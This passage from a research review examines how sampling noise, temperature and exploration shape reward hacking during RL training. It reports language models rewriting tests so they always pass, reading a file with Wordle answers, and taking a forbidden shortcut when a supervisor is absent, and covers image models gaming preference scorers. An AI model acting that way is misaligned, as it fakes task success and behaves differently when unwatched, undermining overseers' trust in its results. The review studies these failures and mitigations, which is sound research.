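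Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so a common behavior can become nearly universal. The 3-billion-parameter model's steady rate would make sense if it cheats almost every time on some problems and almost never on others, though we can't confirm this from the averages. The models also differ in size and in how they cheat. The larger one rewrites the test so that it always passes, and the smaller one changes the target number to match an expression it can compute. For the larger model at least, hacking rates measured at T = 1 would understate how often it hacks at T = 0.

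### Finding a hack without training

A model can also discover and repeat a hack without any change to its weights. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier games. The models could open a file containing the answer, and doing so counted as a hack.

GPT-5-codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before finding the file. After the first hack, they almost always hacked again. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 never hacked in this test.

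The pattern resembles reinforcement, but here the model is learning in context. The record of the earlier game influences what it does next, so the habit should disappear once that record is removed. Some of the repetition may also be a selection effect, because runs with a first hack are likely to be ones where the model was already inclined to hack.

### Does reinforcement learning make hacking more common?

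*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tools and shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, did so in 13.9%. The two models share an architecture and pretraining but differ in all of their post-training, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the gap.

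Experiments that follow one model through training give better evidence that reinforcement is responsible for cheating. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a model using GRPO with a faulty checker. The share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five seeds showed the same pattern. The checker was already accepting many of the model's wrong answers when training began, so this experiment shows reinforcement amplifying an existing behavior rather than the model discovering a new one.

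A weak judge can have a similar effect on longer answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training rewarded answers to medical questions for meeting a list of criteria, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. A panel of stronger models rejected about 39% of the newly credited criteria at the first checkpoint. That share rose by about 25 percentage points during training at all three model sizes, up to 32 billion parameters.

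EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that hacking was harder to produce with reinforcement learning than expected. It suggests that Qwen3 models may not readily carry a tendency to hack from one coding problem to another.

### What happens when the noise changes?

No published experiment appears to vary the training temperature and measure when a language model finds a rare loophole. SimHack's runs all used a temperature of 0.7. The closest test is in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for confidence in its own programs, measured in four ways, instead of using test results. The model learned to raise its score with very short or repetitive answers. The table shows its peak and final accuracy on LiveCodeBench.

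| Measure of confidence | T = 0.8: peak | T = 0.8: end | T = 1.2: peak | T = 1.2: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 11.0% |
| Token entropy | 15.9% | 12.8% | 15.2% | 11.7% |
| Trajectory entropy | 15.2% | 12.9% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| Probability disparity | 15.6% | 13.4% | 15.6% | 11.8% |

Accuracy fell after its peak in every run, and for all four rewards it ended lower at the higher temperature. Jin and colleagues still recommend high temperatures for brief use of such rewards at the start of training. Their peak scores give little support for this recommendation because the average peak was about 15.5% at both temperatures.

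The experiments also tested group sizes (G) of 8, 12 and 16 rollouts per prompt. With self-certainty as the reward, the model's confidence rose fastest at 16 and more slowly at 8 or 12. When the reward came from running tests, training was stable at all three group sizes, and final accuracy was between 15.3% and 15.6%.

We can learn little from these results about how a model discovers loopholes. Almost every group contains some answers that are more confident than others, so the trainer can reward confidence from the first step. By contrast, the trainer can't reinforce a loophole that requires rewriting a test file until the model happens to try it in a rollout.

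#### When the honest behavior is the rare one

Extra exploration could also help a model find the intended behavior. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with G = 4 on simple grid games. In a boat race, the models were supposed to complete laps but earned reward each time they crossed an arrow in the right direction. They learned to step back and forth over one arrow, which earned about 22. Completing laps could have earned about 50, but the models never sampled that strategy, so the trainer couldn't reinforce it.

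An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 made no difference in this game, and a weight of 0.1 reduced the model's output to nonsense. Çağatan and Zhao argue that varying individual tokens is a poor way to find a strategy that needs a long series of consistent moves. The argument for weight noise in section 6 is similar.

In another game, the model could take a forbidden shortcut without penalty whenever a supervisor was absent. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed this behavior, but the model still settled on the shortcut after finding it. Çağatan and Zhao describe both games as failures of exploration. That fits the boat race, where the intended behavior earns more reward. But in the supervisor game, the shortcut earns more reward whenever the supervisor is away, and further exploration would only confirm this.

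### Is it better to find a loophole early?

Low noise can hide a loophole during a short test run. Suppose an exploit depends on a single choice that has a 0.1% probability at temperature T = 1, and the trainer samples 256 rollouts per step for 300 steps. If the policy didn't change, the exploit would appear about 77 times at T = 1 and 242 times at T = 1.2. At T = 0.6, it would appear 0.8 times on average, with a 46% chance of not appearing at all. A developer could conclude that the reward is sound and start a much longer run, in which the model finds the exploit after using most of the compute.

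Higher noise would expose the flaw sooner, while it still takes little effort to fix. This helps only if someone notices the hacks, and 242 among 76,800 rollouts are easy to miss. By the time hacking is obvious, training has already been reinforcing it.

Developers can look for loopholes without training on them. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 samples, about 5% of the rollouts in one of their training runs, to measure how often the policy produced each pattern, and they tested the judge separately. This works for exploits developers already know to look for. Estimating the chance of very rare exploits is harder. EleutherAI tried starting the model's reasoning with text that leads toward an exploit, then correcting for how unlikely that text was. Early in training, the estimates were too low by a factor of about 100 to 100,000.

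### Is exploration the cause or only the timing?

On one view, a faulty reward causes hacking, and exploration only determines when the hacking starts. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) added a bonus to the reward whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned before answering exploited the bonus sooner than models that didn't, but both kinds ended up using the word in nearly every response.

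Better rewards and safeguards also reduce hacking without changing the sampling. One judge that Lyu and colleagues tested almost never accepted a false answer, and no run with that judge led to hacking. Thaman removed shortcuts from the benchmark's environments, for example by blocking access to files with leaked answers, and exploits fell by 87.7% with no loss of task success.

Prime Intellect argues that hacking is also a "dynamics problem", because the same flaw can spread quickly or slowly depending on what else the model can learn. In its experiments with writing tasks, the model took 38 steps to include a secretly rewarded word in half of its answers when the official task was nearly impossible. It took 77 steps when the task was achievable but left room for improvement. In the second case, the hack was still partial when the run ended at step 100. A longer run might have completed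 it, so these results don't rule out the timing view.

The design of those experiments favors the timing view, because the secret word raises the score of any answer that includes it. The best policy under that reward always hacks, and enough training should eventually find it. In *Countdown-Code* and *SimHack*, an honest solution and a hack earn the same reward, so reward alone favors neither. The simple model in section 2 predicts that whichever is already more common will become even more common. If a model solves a problem honestly almost every time, most groups have identical rewards, and a hack in those groups isn't reinforced. Six of the eight models in *Countdown-Code* improved at the real task despite the loophole, which fits this account.

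On hard problems, by contrast, a hack may be the only rollout in its group that earns a reward. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, where an accepted exploit got about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on easy ones, though the hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources. With rewards like these, the timing of a discovery can matter. A high temperature early in training could turn up a hack before legitimate solutions are common enough to compete with it, while the same hack found later might never spread.

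Finding a loophole early is most useful if developers stop training and fix the reward, and one fix may not be enough. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the exploit that had come first in two earlier runs, the model started using a different one only 10 steps later than before in one case and 20 steps later in the other.

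## How does noise contribute to reward hacking in image and video models?

A learned preference score changes slightly with every change in an image's color or texture, so training can reinforce a flaw from the first update, as with the confidence rewards in section 8, and the model rarely has to find a loophole by chance first. Noise therefore has less effect on whether the model finds an exploit than on which images the trainer compares and how strongly their differences change the model.

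### What hacked images look like

The symptoms of reward hacking depend on the reward. Liu and colleagues' survey of GRPO for generative models describes a study in which rewards for human preference led to oversaturated colors and extreme contrast. In the same study, rewards for matching the prompt led to deformed objects, including text that the model distorted in ways that raised its score from a text-recognition system.

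*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu et al., 2025) reports that models trained only on the preference score HPS tended to produce unnatural, "oily" images. The table shows the paper's results for FLUX.1-dev.

| Training reward | HPS | CLIPScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| HPS | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| HPS and CLIPScore | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

Training on HPS alone made images match their prompts less well. Adding CLIPScore to the reward reversed that loss but reduced the HPS gain. But with the older Stable Diffusion v1.4, training on HPS alone raised GenEval from 0.421 to 0.521. A weaker model may have more room for real improvement before it starts to exploit the reward.

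Wang and Yu saw a different symptom, too much fine detail, in models they trained on PickScore and HPS. In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues trained a model on PickScore without a KL penalty, and its images converged on one style and looked almost the same for every seed. They count this as reward hacking, although each picture may be good on its own.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which a reward is hackable if some policy that maximizes it does worse than the original model by the true standard. Nobody can measure the true standard directly, so researchers usually substitute other scoring models, which have their own flaws.

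### Sharing the initial noise

Earlier methods such as DDPO started each rollout from different initial noise. Xue and colleagues give all the rollouts for a prompt the same initial noise, because they found that different noise always led to reward hacking and unstable training in video.

Suppose one starting noise produces a close-up of a glass that would normally score 0.80, and another produces a wide shot that would normally score 0.60. During denoising, an unlucky random draw lowers the close-up's score to 0.78, and a lucky one raises the wide shot's score to 0.62. If the trainer compares these two rollouts, it reinforces the unlucky draw because the close-up still scores higher. If both rollouts start from the wide shot's noise instead, the unlucky draw scores 0.58 and the lucky one scores 0.62, so the trainer reinforces the lucky draw.

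Errors like the one in the first case tend to cancel out over many groups. Apart from the effect of GRPO's division by the standard deviation, using shared rather than separate noise doesn't change the average update and only makes individual updates vary less. It also doesn't change which policy has the highest expected reward, so it can't fix a flaw in the reward.

#### What the comparisons show

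Xue and colleagues show videos that HunyuanVideo generated for one prompt, a splash of water in a glass, as evidence of hacking. Li and colleagues, who developed MixGRPO, provide measurements for images from FLUX.1-dev.

| Initial noise in training | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training (original model) | 0.313 | 0.227 | 1.088 |
| Separate for each rollout | 0.342 | 0.228 | 1.448 |
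| Shared within a group | 0.367 | 0.237 | 1.629 |

They conclude that sharing noise mitigates reward hacking, but these three scores can't establish that, because they trained on all three and hacking raises the scores a model trains on. The model with shared noise could have learned more of what people like, or it could have exploited the three reward models more thoroughly. To tell which happened, the team would need human ratings or a score that neither run trained on. The table does show that sharing noise helps the trainer raise its rewards, as the glass example suggests.

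#### What sharing gives up

With shared noise, the trainer compares only images that start from the same noise. If that noise leads to a poor layout that the injected noise can't change, every image in the group has that layout, and the trainer has no better one to reinforce. The model still trains on many starting noises, because each group gets its own. Sharing would work badly for the video generator in section 5, because noise injected after the start hardly changes the result.

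Sharing noise also makes the images in a group more alike, which brings their rewards closer together. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may then magnify meaningless differences more, as section 5 explained. When He and colleagues removed the division from a run that trained on GenEval, the model's score on HPSv3, a preference measure outside the training reward, rose from 6.73 to 6.91. The original model scored 9.70, so the division explains little of the drop in that run. They didn't test how the division interacts with shared noise.

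Sharing noise during training doesn't keep images varied either. Xue and colleagues show that their model, trained this way, tends to produce similar images from different seeds.

### Noise left in the training images

Flow-GRPO's sampler leaves grain in images when it takes only a few steps (Section 4). According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, reward models can mistake this grain for texture. Wang and Yu traced the root cause of reward hacking to the sampler.

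As in section 4, Wang and Yu themselves claim only that reward models can rank grainy images wrongly. They list reward hacking as an unsolved problem and say that images from their trained models often contain so much detail that it can be seen as a way to "hack" the reward model. The images they show include some from models trained with CPS, their cleaner sampler.

Hacking requires scoring errors that consistently favor something the model can learn to produce. Random errors mostly slow learning down. Equal grain across a group of images doesn't change their ranking, so the trainer can reinforce grain only if some images have more of it than others. The network must also be able to influence the amount, for instance by removing slightly less noise than it should. A network that learned to do this would produce grainy images even with an ODE sampler.

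Xue and colleagues saw something similar when they trained with a noise level above 0.3 (on Dance-GRPO's scale). The finished models sometimes made noisy images even with ODE samplers, which add no noise during sampling, so the grain must have come from the trained network. They don't report how often this happened or whether the noisy images scored higher, so it's unclear whether the reward encouraged grain or merely failed to discourage it.

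The images in *GARDO* suggest that a reward can fail by not measuring some aspects of image quality. After training on text accuracy, the Flow-GRPO model produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds. The text-accuracy reward doesn't reward a clean background, so the background could get worse without lowering the model's reward.

#### Does a cleaner sampler prevent hacking?

Li and colleagues also suspected that leftover grain encourages hacking, and they tried CPS in MixGRPO. HPS rose from 0.367 to 0.369 and ImageReward from 1.629 to 1.645. Unified Reward, which they did not train on, barely changed, from 3.418 to 3.419. If grain had been causing much of the hacking, removing it should have raised Unified Reward more. But MixGRPO adds noise in only four of 25 steps, so CPS probably had little grain to remove.

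Wang and Yu's GenEval runs used ten steps, which makes them a harder test. Without a KL penalty, performance dropped substantially or training collapsed with both CPS and the ordinary sampler. The training score itself fell, so this was instability more than hacking, but it shows that a cleaner sampler can't replace the penalty.

### Uneven updates across denoising steps

The amount of injected noise also affects how strongly the trainer updates each step. The log-probability in section 4 divides by the noise variance, so with less noise, the same change in the network's prediction changes the probability more.

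With ten steps and a = 0.7, Flow-GRPO adds noise of 0.664 in the step that starts at $t$ = 0.9 and 0.074 in the step that starts at $t$ = 0.1. A given change in the predicted velocity shifts the center of each step's distribution by the same distance, but relative to the noise, the shift is nine times larger in the later step. The typical gradient is also nine times larger. If the trainer weights all steps equally, the largest gradients therefore come from the steps that determine texture and fine detail.

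Small noise can also interfere with clipping. Let $\delta$ be the distance that an update moves the center of a step and $s$ the standard deviation of its noise. For a draw that was $\epsilon$ standard deviations from the old center, the log of the ratio between its new and old probabilities is

$$\log r = \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{s} - \frac{\delta^2}{2s^2}$$

The first term averages to zero, but the second is always negative, and it is 81 times as large at $t$ = 0.1 as at $t$ = 0.9. If the program averages the log-probabilities over the many numbers in an image, the first term mostly cancels and the second remains, so the ratio tends to fall below 1.

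According to the survey, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *GRPO-Guard* that the average ratio in Flow-GRPO falls below 1 as training continues, while the clipping limits stay centered on 1.

Dance-GRPO, for example, allows ratios from 0.9999 to 1.0001. If the typical ratio falls to 0.9999, about half of the low-scoring images are below the lower limit, and the trainer stops pushing the model away from them. The ratio for a typical high-scoring image can rise by 0.0002 instead of 0.0001 before it is clipped. Clipping therefore does less to limit the reinforcement of high-scoring images, including those with inflated scores.

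GRPO-Guard divides each ratio by the average to center it on 1 again, and it reweights the gradients so that extreme ratios don't dominate. Wang and colleagues compared it with Flow-GRPO using a "gold" score, a separate measure of quality. As Flow-GRPO's training score rose, its gold score kept falling, and its images lost detail, variety and agreement with the prompt. GRPO-Guard reached a comparable training score with a stable gold score, so it didn't avoid hacking just by learning less. This is good evidence that hacking depends on the update rule as well as the reward. But neither fix changes how much noise the sampler adds, so the comparison doesn't show how hacking varies with the noise level.

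#### Damage in steps without noise

Uneven updates can't explain all the damage to fine detail. Li and colleagues used their trained model for only the first part of denoising and let the original model finish the image. When the trained model performed 80% of the steps, HPS was 0.366 and Unified Reward was 3.411. When it performed all of them, HPS rose to 0.369 but Unified Reward fell to 3.378, close to the original model's 3.369. The trained model's last few steps slightly raised HPS, a training reward, but erased most of the gain in Unified Reward.

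With MixGRPO's default settings, the moving window of noise has reached only about the 15th of 25 steps after 300 iterations. The last five steps therefore had no injected noise or direct updates, so they must have changed through the weights they share with earlier steps.

### Restraints that leave the noise alone

The clearest evidence about the reward comes from experiments that keep the sampler fixed and vary how freely training can increase the score. In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, each with and without a KL penalty. They measured quality on DrawBench, a varied prompt set. DeQA in the table is a learned measure of image quality.

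| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on that reward | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy | No | 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The two GenEval models placed and counted objects equally well, but only the one without a penalty lost much image quality. A high GenEval score therefore didn't require that loss, but nothing in the reward kept the rest of the picture from deteriorating.

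With PickScore as the reward, quality held up without the penalty, probably because PickScore measures much the same things as the quality tests. But the outputs collapsed into one style, which the penalty prevented. The penalty also slowed training, and some prompts still led to hacking even with it.

As section 4 showed, the same penalty coefficient restrains the model much more when the noise level is low. A developer who changes the noise level but keeps the coefficient therefore also changes how much this remedy protects against hacking.

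#### Penalizing only suspicious images

GARDO applies the KL penalty to only about 10% of the images in each batch, those whose training reward is least trustworthy. To find them, it compares each image's rank on the training reward with its rank on two other reward models, Aesthetic and ImageReward. If an image beats 95% of its batch on text accuracy, the training reward, but only 20% and 30% on the other two, its uncertainty is 0.95 minus their average of 0.25, or 0.70. An image that does about equally well on all three has an uncertainty near zero and is usually not penalized.

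GARDO makes two further changes to help the model keep exploring. It periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy, so that the penalty doesn't hold training near its starting point. It also multiplies each image's advantage, when positive, by the image's distance from the most similar one in its group, as measured by a vision network. Low-scoring images get no such bonus, so the model isn't rewarded just for making unusual images.

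He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps.

| Method | GenEval | HPSv3 | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63% | 9.70 | 0.83 | 21.8 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 95% | 6.73 | 0.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO with a penalty on every image | 81% | 10.17 | 0.97 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity part | 95% | 8.61 | 0.90 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 95% | 9.27 | 0.95 | 25.0 |

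GARDO matched the GenEval score of unrestrained training and avoided most of the loss in HPSv3. The other two columns are less independent, because GARDO uses ImageReward to choose which images to penalize, and it also rewards distance between images during training. Penalizing every image protected quality best but left GenEval at 81%. Liu and colleagues reached 95% with a penalty in Flow-GRPO, so the run that reached 81% may just have needed more time.

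A selective penalty can also allow new behavior. A model trained with GARDO on prompts for one to nine objects drew exactly ten objects 38% of the time, compared with 28% for a model trained with GRPO without a penalty and 1% for the original model.

### How much of the hacking comes from noise?

The reward seems to matter more than the noise. Adding CLIPScore to HPS restored FLUX's ability to follow prompts, and a KL penalty prevented most of the quality loss in Flow-GRPO. No comparable experiment changes only the noise and measures quality independently at the same training score. Li and colleagues attribute hacking to the limits of the reward model rather than to the training algorithm, although they credit shared initial noise with reducing it.

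Hacking also occurs without injected noise. The DiffusionNFT model in section 7 trained on images from an ODE sampler, which injects no noise, yet it learned to produce plain white backgrounds that make objects easier to count. The initial noise still differed between images, so this example does not rule it out as a necessary cause.

The strongest evidence that noise directly causes reward hacking is the grain that Xue and colleagues found after training at high noise levels. Their claim that separate initial noise always leads to reward hacking in video could also be right, but one visual example is weak evidence for "always", and the image results from MixGRPO measure something else. GRPO-Guard's results suggest that noise contributes less directly, because its size distorts the updates and weakens the limits on exploiting a flawed reward.

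Better control of noise could make hacking worse, because shared starting noise and cleaner samplers help a trainer raise any reward, including a flawed one. In Wang and Yu's experiments, CPS reached higher PickScores than Flow-GRPO's sampler, but the images still had too much detail.
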